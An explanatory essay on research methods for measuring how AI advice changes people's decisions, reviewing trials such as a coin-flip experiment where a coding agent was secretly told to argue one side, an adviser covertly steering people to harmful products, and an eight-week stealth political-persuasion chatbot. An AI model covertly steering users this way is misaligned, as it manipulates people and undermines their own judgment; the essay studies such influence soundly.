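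Second thoughts can also make one kind of advice look more influential than another. In a judge–advisor experiment with 384 people, Roberts found that participants gave more weight to advice to invest less than to advice to invest more. Cautious advice may be more persuasive, but second thoughts could produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone starts at $50 and would come down by $4 on reflection, and advice moves people $8 in whichever direction it points. People advised to invest $30 would end at $38, a weight of 0.6, and people advised to invest $70 would end at $54, a weight of 0.2. The advice to invest less would appear to have three times the influence, even though both pieces of advice had the same effect.

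### Asking again without advice

Researchers can correct for this by randomly assigning some people to answer twice without advice in between. The difference between the two groups' final answers, $60 − $48 = $12, is the average effect of the advice among people who have already stated an answer. Regression to the mean and second thoughts affect both groups, so they cancel out.

There are two reasonable ways to convert the $12 into a corrected weight. Dividing it by the $40 between the first answer and the advice gives 0.3, while dividing it by the $32 between the advice and where people would have ended up without the advice gives 0.375. The uncorrected weight was 0.5. Reporting the effect in dollars is simpler.

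The group without advice needs as much time to think as the other group. If researchers ask that group twice in quick succession, people may just repeat their first answer, and the researchers will credit the advice with changes of mind that more time alone would have produced. Conlon and Schwardmann used people's leanings only to sort them, so their results don't depend on using the first answer as a baseline. But their no-chat group went straight to the decision, so some of the effect of chatting could come from having three more minutes to think about the problem.

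### The Solomon four-group design

Asking people again without advice doesn't show whether the first question changed how people responded to the advice. If stating an answer makes people less willing to change it, the $12 estimate is correct for people who have stated one but too low for everyone else. That would include most chatbot users outside experiments, who rarely record an answer before asking for advice.

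In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design that deals with this. Researchers randomize the first question as well as the advice, which makes four groups. These are invented average final answers:

| | Advice | No advice | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked first | $60 | $48 | $12 |
| Not asked first | $68 | $46 | $22 |

Among people who got no advice, asking the first question raised the final answer by only $2. But asking it cut the effect of the advice from $22 to $12, presumably because people stood by their first answer. A study with only the top row would therefore underestimate by almost half the effect of the advice on people who were not asked the first question. With other numbers, the study could overestimate that effect, for instance if the first question made people think of gaps in their knowledge that the advice then filled.

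The bottom row has no first answers, so researchers can't calculate any individual's weight on advice. They have to compare group averages, as in any other randomized trial.

The design also needs many participants. With four groups of equal size, the estimate of how much the first question changes the effect of the advice has twice the standard error of the estimate of the advice's average effect. Detecting a $10 change in the effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting a $10 average effect. Leaving out the first question altogether reduces precision, because first answers help to explain final ones. If the two have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answer removes about half of the variance in final answers (0.7² = 0.49), so a trial needs only about half as many people.

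A cheaper compromise is to ask the first question days or weeks earlier, mixed in with many others, so that people are less likely to remember their answer. This reduces the first answer's influence on the second, but gives people more time to change their views.

### First answers over a long interaction

A single estimate taken before the advice works badly for Ruth, mainly because her circumstances change over time. She might put her chance of resigning at 40% on the first evening. Eight weeks later, she has seen her bonus, had a row with her manager and watched a colleague leave. Without the chatbot, her estimate could now be almost anything, and the original 40% is of little help in predicting it.

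Asking Ruth more often doesn't solve the problem. Suppose users like her have one long conversation about work every Sunday. Each conversation raises their average stated chance of resigning by 6 points, and 3 of those points fade before the next one. Adding up the changes within eight conversations gives 48 points. Comparing the first Sunday with the ninth gives 24, a rise from 40 to 64. If a randomized group without the chatbot goes from 40 to 52 over the same weeks, the chatbot accounts for 12 of those 24 points.

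A fresh prior taken at the start of the fifth Sunday would be 52. Using it as a baseline would count the chatbot's effect over the first four weeks as the users' own opinion. Musso and Kappes's investment game may have had a small version of this problem. By round 20 a participant had already seen 19 recommendations, and anyone who had picked up the advisor's habits would have carried them into the answer they gave before the next recommendation. Weight on advice is measured from that answer, so it would miss this part of the influence.

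Repeated questions may also change the people who answer them. Answering a survey every Sunday about how likely she is to resign gives Ruth a weekly reason to think about resigning. Giving the same survey to a group without the chatbot would keep the comparison fair, but people in both groups would then think about leaving their jobs more than most employees do.

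## An experiment that set the assistant's opinion by coin flip

Researchers can give everyone the assistant and choose at random which side it takes, so they don't have to ask people's opinions beforehand. If people's decisions then tend to match the side their assistant took, the assistant has influenced them.

In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported an experiment of this kind with 50 analysts who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics used to work out what caused what. The researchers work at or with Anthropic, which makes the assistant they tested. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), begins from the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still decide for themselves what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

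### The task and the hidden instructions

Each participant played the lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. The cooperative wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. The cooperative's board was looking for a productivity gain of about 3–4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Participants had to estimate the gain from data on the farms, give a confidence interval, and recommend what to do. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, using the Claude Opus 4.8 model.

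The work involved five judgment calls, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces from the researchers' own diagram:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare their productivity, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much their productivity changed over time |
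| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, so the researchers couldn't score anyone as right or wrong. They could see whether people agreed with the assistant.

A separate coin flip for each participant and each decision determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes the instructions, which the researchers put in a system prompt hidden from participants. The agent had to argue honestly for its assigned option, without falsifying data, and switch if the data clearly favoured the other one. In practice it influenced people by "making the case for only one option", and it rarely explained why a competent analyst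 might prefer the alternative. Nobody guessed that its opinions had been set in advance.

### The four registered estimates

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option that their agent favoured 86% of the time. The researchers had registered four estimates as their main results, all of them effects of the agent's leaning:

| What the leaning might change | Effect in percentage points | p-value |
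|---|---|---|
| The choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending something at odds with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side one had already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the chance of getting an effect at least this large if the leaning made no difference.

Averaged over the four decisions, people chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Fifty people made four decisions each, giving about 200 decisions. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 62 to 82 points. It may be wider, since someone who defers once may well defer again, but chance can't plausibly explain an effect this large.

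The effect on the final recommendation is much less certain. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of about 35 points (p = 0.069). The third estimate concerns people such as an analyst who finds a gain of 6%, well above the board's threshold, and still recommends ending the service. For this estimate, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of about 50 points.

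The 17 points understate the agent's influence on the recommendation, because they measure only the effect of the fifth coin, which determined what the agent said about the recommendation itself. The other four coins had already shaped the analysis on which the recommendation rested. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that someone who knew only those four leanings could have predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for someone who always guessed the more common recommendation. They did not register this analysis in advance, and if they fitted the prediction rule to the same 50 people, the 82% is a little too high. Still, the result is plausible, because an analyst who has accepted the agent's choice of measure, method, farms and weights has little left to decide.

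The last estimate covers people who had taken a side before the agent opposed or supported it. KIberblick reports that 60% of them switched when the agent disagreed. An effect of 53 points implies that about 7% switched when it agreed. These figures probably come from few decisions, because the agent spoke first 77% of the time. The effect is also the difference between opposition and support, so it may include people who would have changed their minds if the agent hadn't supported them.

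### Why the coin makes a no-AI group unnecessary

If the researchers had let the agent form its own opinions and found that analysts agreed with it 86% of the time, they would have learned very little, because the analysts might have followed the agent, or both might have preferred crop yield per hectare as the obvious measure. The second explanation is a serious possibility, since an agent without assigned leanings picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

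Because a fair coin decides which option the agent favours, analysts who ignore the agent will match it 50% of the time on average, whatever they prefer. If 70% of them prefer option A, they will match an agent that favours A 70% of the time and an agent that favours B 30% of the time, which averages to 50%. If 95% prefer A, the average of 95% and 5% is also 50%. The researchers don't know what anyone would have chosen alone, but they can still conclude that any matching above 50% must come from the agent.

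The 86% and the 72 points are two ways of expressing the same result. In the simplest case, 86% of people choose A when the agent favours A, and 14% choose it when the agent favours B. The difference is 72 points. But this is a comparison between two agents, like the comparison between flattering and critical AI, and it combines two influences in the same way:

share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B = (push towards A) + (push towards B)

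Each push is measured from the share of people who would choose A without an agent, and the experiment doesn't reveal that share. Here are four possibilities, with changes in the share choosing A:

| Would choose A unaided | Effect of an agent favouring A | Effect of an agent favouring B |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0 | −72 |
| 70% | +16 | −56 |
| 50% | +36 | −36 |
| 14% | +72 | 0 |

Both rows fit the data equally well. In the top row, an agent that favours A changes nothing on average, because people would have chosen A just as often without it. In the bottom row, the same agent changes the choices of 72 people in 100.

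The results still show that at least one of the pushes must be 36 points or more, because the two add up to 72 points whatever people would have done alone. A trial comparing two versions of an assistant can therefore show that at least one version has a large effect compared with no assistant, but not which one.

This design can't measure an effect that is the same whichever way the coin falls, because it compares the two groups only with each other. For example, using any agent might make analysts hurry, or steer them away from a third method they would have picked on their own.

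### How many people would follow either way

An average effect usually says little about how many individuals changed their decisions. Here the effect is so large that it says quite a lot. Faced with a choice between A and B, there are only four kinds of people:

- those who choose A whatever the agent favours (a share we can call a);
- those who choose B whatever it favours (b);
- followers, who choose whichever option it favours (f);
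- contrarians, who choose whichever option it opposes (c).

When the agent favours A, the people who choose A are the first kind and the followers, so a + f = 0.86. When it favours B, the people who choose A are the first kind and the contrarians, so a + c = 0.14. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

f − c = 0.72

The share of contrarians can't be negative, so followers make up at least 72% of people. Contrarians are among the 14% who choose A when the agent favours B, so their share can't exceed 14%. Followers therefore make up at most 0.72 + 0.14, or 86%.

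| | Always A | Always B | Followers | Contrarians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrarians | 14% | 14% | 72% | 0% |
| As many contrarians as possible | 0% | 0% | 86% | 14% |

So between 72% and 86% of people would have chosen whichever side the coin assigned to their agent. The range is much wider when the effect is weaker. If 60% chose A when the agent favoured it and 40% when it didn't, the share who would follow the agent either way could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

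The calculation treats 86% and 14% as exact, but a sample of 50 gives only rough estimates. If the true difference were 62 points, the minimum would be 62% rather than 72%. The calculation also assumes that each person has a definite choice under each leaning, and that other participants' coins don't affect that choice. Because the results combine four decisions, the range describes the share of people who would follow the assistant, averaged across those decisions, not the share who would follow it on all four.

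The even split between 86% and 14% is also an assumption. People might choose A 95% of the time when the agent favours A and 23% of the time when the agent favours B, which also gives a difference of 72 points and an average match of 86%. The minimum would still be 72%, but the maximum would fall to 77%, because only 77% of people would choose B when the agent favours B. No uneven split can raise the maximum above 86%.

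An analyst counts as a follower in this sense whether they found the agent's argument convincing or thought the choice unimportant and went along. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two. KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which suggests that they often followed the agent without being persuaded.

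The same reasoning gives a minimum for the share of decisions that the agent changed. Half the time, the coin makes the agent favour the option that a follower would not have chosen alone, and the follower chooses it anyway. At least 72% of people are followers, so at least 36% of the decisions in the experiment differed from what those people would have decided without the agent. As with Ruth's resignation, nobody can say which decisions these were.

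### What participants said afterwards

After the task, the researchers asked participants about their decisions. Most correctly remembered what they had chosen, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

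News reports took this as proof that experts follow AI without noticing, but the evidence that they follow it is stronger than the evidence that they don't notice. Analysts explaining why they measured yield per hectare would normally give a farming or statistical reason, not name the colleague who suggested it. Repeating an argument doesn't prove influence either, since someone who had always preferred yield per hectare might give the same obvious reason for it. And the 52% were rating the recommendation, the one decision on which the agent's direct influence was small and uncertain. They may have overlooked how much its earlier suggestions had determined the result, but it wasn't unreasonable to call the last step their own.

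Even a perfectly honest and observant participant couldn't supply the missing baseline, because remembering what you chose and why doesn't tell you what you would have chosen without the agent. Suppose the researchers had asked everyone what they would have chosen without it, and everyone had said "the same". Then 86% of the group whose agent favoured A would claim that they would have chosen A anyway, compared with 14% of the group whose agent favoured B. But a coin flip assigned participants to the two groups, so about the same share of each group should have chosen A unaided. At least 36% of participants would therefore have to be wrong.

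Experience may make people more confident in their accounts of their decisions without making those accounts more accurate. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years' experience, yet the prices swayed their valuations as much as students'. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and pointed to the features of the house or the neighbourhood.

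Ratings of an adviser are no better a guide. Nonalgorithmic reports that, in the experiment with covertly misaligned advisers, 97.5% of people who discussed purchases with the neutral version called it helpful. The share was only about 11 percentage points lower for one of the versions that steered people towards harmful products.

Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Reading their conversations has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each decision to the user or to Claude. The model attributed about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, to users. That is useful to know, but a user who hears only the case for yield per hectare and types "yes, let's use that" has also made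 a decision. The transcript doesn't show what that user would have typed if Claude had argued for the other measure.

### How far the results reach

All the figures come from one task with invented data. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and people may hold firmer views in a field they know well. Almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. IT之家 reports that none of the four factors examined (research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI) reliably reduced the agent's influence, but a sample of 50 is too small to detect any but very large differences between such groups.

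The small sample matters most for the final recommendation, which each person made only once. In a simple comparison of two groups, researchers would need about 130 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 17 points. Registering the analysis before the study starts would also help. Herdağdelen and colleagues published their plan after the first 17 participants had begun, so it protects less well against choosing an analysis to suit the results. No reasonable choice of analysis could have produced the 72 points without a real effect, but such choices can easily determine whether a p-value near 0.069 falls above or below the usual 0.05 threshold.

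A more basic limit is that the researchers told the agent to take sides. Ordinary assistants may present both options more evenly, which would influence people less. The researchers recommend that agents give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first, but they didn't test either remedy. Even without instructions, though, the agent was hardly neutral, since it regularly picked the same five options.

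Because of that regularity, real users don't get an opinion set by coin flip. If an agent nearly always favours A, it pushes nearly everyone who uses it towards A, and its influence depends on how many would have chosen A anyway. If 70% would have, an agent that favours A raises that share by 16 percentage points, while one that favours B lowers it by 56. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that many teams using the same model could arrive at a false consensus. Whether those teams would have disagreed without the model also depends on the unknown share who would have chosen A anyway.

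Eleven people did the analysis without AI, but they had chosen to, so they are not a control group and can't provide that share. Serious errors in method or code affected 55% of their analyses, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65. IT之家 presents these differences as benefits of using AI. They may be, but they could also reflect who chose to work without it.

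Eleven analysts working alone would be too few even if they had been assigned at random. If six of them chose A, the share who would choose A unaided could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 80%, so an agent favouring A could have raised it by 6 to 61 percentage points. To estimate the unaided share for a single decision to within 10 points either way, the researchers would need to assign about 100 analysts at random to work alone.

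## Experiments on advice that people ask for

Researchers gave the analysts in Anthropic's experiment an agent to use, whereas Ruth opened her chatbot because she wanted to talk about her job. To measure how advice influences people who ask for it, researchers need to know what those people would have decided without it. People who ask for advice aren't a random sample. Many ask because they are undecided, or because they have nearly decided and want reassurance. If a study turns them away, they may ask someone else.

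### What an average over everyone hides

Suppose 40% of employees would ask a chatbot whether to resign, and the conversation makes them 20 percentage points more likely to do it. The other 60% would never ask. If researchers sat them down for the same conversation anyway, it would move them by only 2 points. With invented resignation rates, the full picture is:

| | Share of employees | Resign without the conversation | Resign after it | Effect |
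|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would ask | 40% | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Would not ask | 60% | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 18% | 27.2% | 9.2 points |

A trial that gives the conversation to a random half of all employees measures an average effect of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.2 points. That average is correct, but it is less than half the 20-point effect on people who would ask and more than four times the 2-point effect on people who wouldn't. Launching the chatbot, however, would have an average effect of 0.4 × 20 = 8 points across all employees, since the other 60% wouldn't use it.

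Simply comparing askers with non-askers would overstate the effect here, as it did for Ruth and Omar, giving 50 − 10 = 40 points. Nor can we correct the 9.2 figure by assuming that askers are always easier to sway, because someone who has already decided and wants a chatbot to agree may be harder to sway than a colleague who has never thought about leaving.

Real averages can hide this kind of split. Shi and colleagues asked 1,894 people how good they expected advice from an AI and from a human listener to be, and the average ratings differed by 0.01 points. But people who chose to talk to the AI rated its advice 0.63 points above a human's, while people who chose a human rated the human's advice 1.26 points above the AI's.

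People also shape the advice they get by how they ask for it. In the survey for *AI Financial Advice* (2026), 48% of US respondents had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the past three months, most often about saving and investing. Men and women received different investment advice, and an earlier version of *AI Financial Advice* attributes two-thirds of the difference to the prompts they wrote. The other third arose because the model answered the same prompts differently when the researchers changed the gender label. A trial that sends everybody one standard paragraph of advice would miss the effect of people's own prompts, because the paragraph answers a question that most recipients would have worded differently or not asked.

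### Following advice on health, careers and relationships

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that came fairly close to real advice-seeking. The researchers, mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 2,302 people in the UK choose health, careers or relationships and answer questions about their own situation. Most participants then discussed their chosen subject with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them one of eight versions, which differed in how cautious and how specific the model's instructions were and whether it could see the person's answers. A control group talked to the model about hobbies and interests instead.

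In a survey two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem reported following the model's advice. About 95% of participants returned for the survey, at similar rates in every group, so attrition is not a major concern.

The 75.6% is the share of people who followed the AI's advice, not the share whose behaviour it changed. Someone who went to bed earlier after the model told them to counts as having followed its advice, even if they had already decided to do so. The figure alone is therefore compatible with the advice having changed nobody's behaviour, or that of everyone who followed it.

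The control group doesn't show whether the advice changed what people did, because its members also received advice from the model, though about hobbies. Of these, 59.5% reported following it. To find out whether telling people to update their CV makes them do it, researchers need to know how many people update their CV without being told. The difference of 16 points shows that people report following personal advice more often than hobby advice. Part of the reason may be that the model made more suggestions per conversation when it discussed personal problems. If people had a 30% chance of following each suggestion, independently of the others, 66% of those given three suggestions would follow at least one, compared with 30% of those given only one.

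The researchers could also have measured how many people would have done what the model recommended without seeing its advice. The control group had also chosen a subject and answered the questions about it, so the model could have written recommendations for them that they never saw. Weeks later, the researchers could have asked everyone whether they had done the specific things on their list. If 76% of those who saw their list had done them, and 65% of those who didn't, the advice would account for 11 of those 76 percentage points.

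Luettgau and colleagues randomized whether the model could see people's answers, and access to them raised the reported rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This comparison is ambiguous, because a model with more information about someone can give better advice, but it can also recommend what that person was going to do anyway. People were also more likely to follow advice they had found surprising, which suggests real influence because they were presumably less likely to have been planning to do it already. However, this is a correlation, and the researchers warn against interpreting it causally. They also note that people may misremember what they did or give the answer they think the researchers want.

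*Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalised models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues as evidence that people don't adopt AI advice blindly. In that experiment, few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. This result makes it less likely that people will report following whatever a chatbot suggests, but it doesn't show how many of Luettgau's participants would have acted the same way without the advice.

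The trial's evidence on well-being is firmer, because researchers can measure well-being the same way whether or not someone got advice. Participants who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

### Inflation and household spending

Researchers can also measure spending whether or not people get advice. In July 2026, Gorodnichenko and Heil surveyed about 4,000 Americans for *What Would Jeeves Do?* (2026) and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group learned the recent inflation rate. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third group did both, and the control group did neither.

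People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. The conversation barely changed how uncertain they were about inflation, how they explained it, or how well they understood economic concepts. But it changed how their expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. A study that tested only what people believed or understood afterwards could have concluded that the AI had almost no influence.

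Economists call the link from expectations to spending *pass-through*. In its simplest form, it is

pass-through = change in spending / change in expected inflation

Having four groups lets researchers calculate it twice, once without the AI and once with it. These are invented averages:

| | Expected inflation | Monthly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | $3,000 |
| Inflation information | 6% | $3,020 |
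| AI conversation | 4% | $2,950 |
| Both | 6% | $2,910 |

Without the AI, information that raises expected inflation by 2 percentage points raises spending by $20, or $10 per point, perhaps because people buy things before prices go up. With the AI, the same information lowers spending by $40, or $20 per point. The AI itself lowers spending by $50 among people who expect 4% inflation and by $110 among people who expect 6%.

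In a case like this, the AI's influence varies with circumstances. A trial in a year of stable prices would underestimate the same assistant's influence when prices are rising fast. Selection makes this problem worse, because the people who ask a chatbot about inflation are probably the ones most worried about it.

Gorodnichenko and Heil let people choose their questions but randomly selected who had a conversation with the AI, so the result is an average over people who would have asked and people who wouldn't. The control group also wasn't given a comparable five minutes to think. Adding a group that wrote about their budgets without getting a reply would show how much of the effect came from the AI.

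### A real donation

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The decision was binding. The researchers randomly assigned people to chat about the decision with ChatGPT beforehand, chat about it with another participant, or decide without a chat. The final sample had 423 decision-makers.

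| | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Human advice | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| No advice | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the paper's title goes a little further than the data support in saying that neither kind of advice changes behaviour. Judging by the reported test, AI advice could have lowered the average donation by as much as £10, a third of what people gave without advice, or raised it by as much as £1. Maier and colleagues also calculated a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. When they compared AI advice with no advice, the hypothesis of no difference predicted the data 2.4 times as well as the hypothesis of some difference. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of no difference at about 70%.

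The trial would have been unlikely to detect an effect even if everyone had followed the AI's suggestions. The AI suggested an amount in 64% of conversations, and these amounts averaged £36.7, only £6.3 more than people gave without advice. If everyone who received a suggestion had donated that amount and nobody else had changed their donation, the average donation would have risen by about £4, which is less than the margin of error.

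The AI's suggestions were modest because it adapted to the person it was talking to. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested about as much as the human advisors did (£35.9 on average). People rated the AI as much more convincing than the human advisors, who wrote about 65 words per conversation compared with the AI's 525. But even persuasive advice will rarely change an average by much if it stays close to what people already intend.

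The comparison with no advice is also flawed because people in the two advice groups stated a provisional amount before chatting, while people in the third group did not. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of stating an amount with the effect of the advice. The missing provisional amounts also made the comparison less precise. In the advice groups, provisional amounts explained about two-thirds of the variation in final ones. If the researchers had asked everybody for a provisional amount, and these had predicted final amounts equally well in the no-advice group, the margin of error for AI advice against none would have shrunk from nearly £6 to a little over £3.

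Like the other two trials, this one doesn't show what happens to people who look for advice, because the researchers decided who would get it.

### Randomizing among people who want advice

Researchers can respect the choice to ask by offering the conversation, recording who accepts, and then running the lottery among those people. In the resignation example, this method estimates the 20-point effect directly, and a trial needs only about 90 askers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. The researchers would have to approach about 450 employees to find 180 askers.

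Researchers can also randomize everyone and compare the effects on people who did and didn't want the advice, as Shi and colleagues did with their AI and human listeners. People who wanted the AI were 1.22 points more satisfied if they got it than if they got a human. Among those who wanted a human, the AI raised satisfaction by only 0.52 points. A trial that ignored preferences would have produced only an average of these two effects.

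The partner people had originally wanted mattered much less for their next choice. Overall, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human, and the effect was about as strong whichever partner they had wanted. Selection can therefore distort one result in a study and hardly affect another, and researchers can't know which results it distorts until they have recorded people's preferences.

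Shi and colleagues asked people to choose between two listeners, but someone who prefers an AI to a stranger might rather talk to nobody. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks included an investment and a gift to a stranger. A person may want help with the first but not the second, so demand for AI is best measured separately for each task. A survey also can't easily reproduce the moment of asking, so someone might answer that they don't want an AI's help and then use a chatbot later that day.

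People who wanted a conversation but lost the lottery may be annoyed, and may give worse ratings or decide more hastily than if nobody had offered them one. They may also find help elsewhere. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. In their written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an AI.

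Suppose half the employees who are refused the chatbot talk to a friend instead, and the friend makes them 12 points more likely to resign. The resignation rate among all those refused rises from 30% to 36%, and the measured effect of the chatbot falls from 20 points to 14. Fourteen points is the correct effect compared with what people would otherwise do, but it is too low compared with no advice at all. Researchers should therefore ask refused participants whether they got advice elsewhere, and from whom.

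### Randomizing an invitation

In an *encouragement design*, everyone can use the chatbot, and the researchers send a random half of the participants an invitation, a reminder or a free subscription. Medical researchers have used the method for decades, for example by randomly choosing which doctors get reminders to offer flu vaccinations.

The invitation makes some extra people ask. If it affects decisions only through them, researchers can work out the effect of asking by division:

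effect of asking = difference in decisions between the groups / difference in the share who asked

Suppose 40% of employees ask for advice without an invitation and 60% ask with one, while 26% of the uninvited group and 27% of the invited group resign. Dividing the 1-point difference in resignations by the 20-point difference in asking gives an effect of 5 percentage points among people who asked because they were invited. The same division can correct for people who never receive the treatment researchers assigned to them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), for example, a chatbot was meant to promote a universal basic income but hadn't mentioned it to 71% of the people assigned to it by the end of the first week.

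The division relies on two assumptions besides random assignment. The first is that the invitation does not influence the decision by itself. "Thinking of leaving your job? Ask our assistant" could easily put the idea into someone's head, so a neutral reminder that the assistant exists is safer. The second is that the invitation does not discourage people who would otherwise have asked.

Even if both assumptions hold, the 5 points apply only to people who would ask if invited but not otherwise. Ruth asks either way, so she has no effect on the difference between the groups, and the trial cannot measure the 20-point effect the chatbot has on people like her. The design therefore suits a company deciding whether to advertise its assistant, but it is a poor way to study the assistant's effect on its keenest users.

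It also needs very large samples. In the example, the invitation leads only a fifth of people to ask for advice, and the advice moves them by 5 points, so the groups differ by 1 point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 30,000 people in each group. A stronger incentive would help by getting more people to ask, but the more researchers pay people to ask, the less the advice resembles advice they would seek on their own.

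### Delaying access

Researchers can also promise everyone the assistant and randomize when they get it. For example, half of the employees who sign up could start today and the other half in a month. During that month, the second half serves as a control group of people who also wanted the assistant.

The method suits companies, which often release new features in stages anyway. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) shows why those stages should be randomized. A US wealth management platform introduced an AI assistant in November 2024, and customers began using it at different times. Baldinger compared how their portfolios changed around adoption and estimated that the assistant shifted investment from individual stocks towards index funds by 7.6 percentage points. The data are unusually good because they link customers' questions to their trades. But customers chose when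 to start. If some opened the assistant because they had just resolved to sort out their finances, they might have bought index funds that month without it. If the platform had given customers access on random dates, such resolutions would have been as common among those still waiting as among those with access.

Waiting for access can also change decisions. Ruth might put off resigning until she can discuss it with the chatbot she will get next month. Suppose 20% of people with immediate access resign within the month, compared with 8% of those waiting, but 14% would have resigned if nobody had promised them a chatbot. The trial would measure an effect of 12 percentage points when the true effect is 6. Researchers can reduce the problem by not telling people exactly when they will get access, or by studying decisions with a fixed deadline, such as choosing a pension plan by the end of the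 month.

A delay also limits how long the study can measure the assistant's effect. Once the second group has the assistant, researchers can no longer use that group to estimate what the first would have done without it.

### When refusing help is wrong or pointless

Refusing a chatbot to someone who wants help choosing a sofa does no harm, but refusing one to someone asking about chest pain or a violent partner is harder to justify. Delaying access by a month is no better than refusing it if the person has to decide tonight. Researchers usually defend withholding a treatment by saying that nobody knows whether it works. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues gives that defence some support, since people who discussed their problems with the AI were no better off weeks later than people who discussed their hobbies. But this result was an average over a general sample after one conversation,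 so it can't show that a particular person in distress would lose nothing.

Ethics committees and researchers tend to keep the most serious cases out of trials. Luettgau and colleagues limited themselves to a single structured conversation partly for ethical and safety reasons, and thought it would be very challenging ethically to vary how serious people's problems were. They also used a filter to replace potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. It replaced only 0.09% of the model's messages, but it made the assistant they tested slightly safer than the one the public uses. These precautions seem right, but they mean that trials provide the least evidence about the heavy or desperate users who cause the most concern.

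Refusing to give participants advice is often impractical too, because they can open another chatbot within seconds, and those who most want advice are the most likely to do so.

For urgent or serious decisions, researchers can help everyone who asks and randomize the kind of help. Some people might get the ordinary assistant, others a version that sets out the case for each option before recommending one, and others a trained human adviser. This design doesn't measure what people would have decided with no help, but researchers shouldn't withhold help from somebody with chest pain to find out.

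## An eight-week trial of a chatbot that argued a political position

Researchers can randomize an assistant's instructions instead of access to it, so that nobody has to go without help and the trial can run for weeks alongside people's ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla did this with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. In August and September 2026, some of these voters used a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), which is regular, unconditional payments to everyone.

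The worry behind the trial is that a company could quietly alter a popular chatbot to steer its users' politics. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Most experiments on AI persuasion can't show how well such tampering would work, because they pay people to discuss an assigned political question with a chatbot, and nobody knows how many of them would have done so otherwise.

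### Four weeks of ordinary use

The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, file uploads and voice, and invited people to bring over a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they already used. For the first four weeks, nobody's chatbot had instructions about UBI. Participants earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim.

Those four weeks gave people time to get used to the chatbot, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. If the persuasion had started on the first day, the trial would have measured how people respond to an unfamiliar website. The researchers also asked about UBI repeatedly during those weeks, which made the later estimates more precise.

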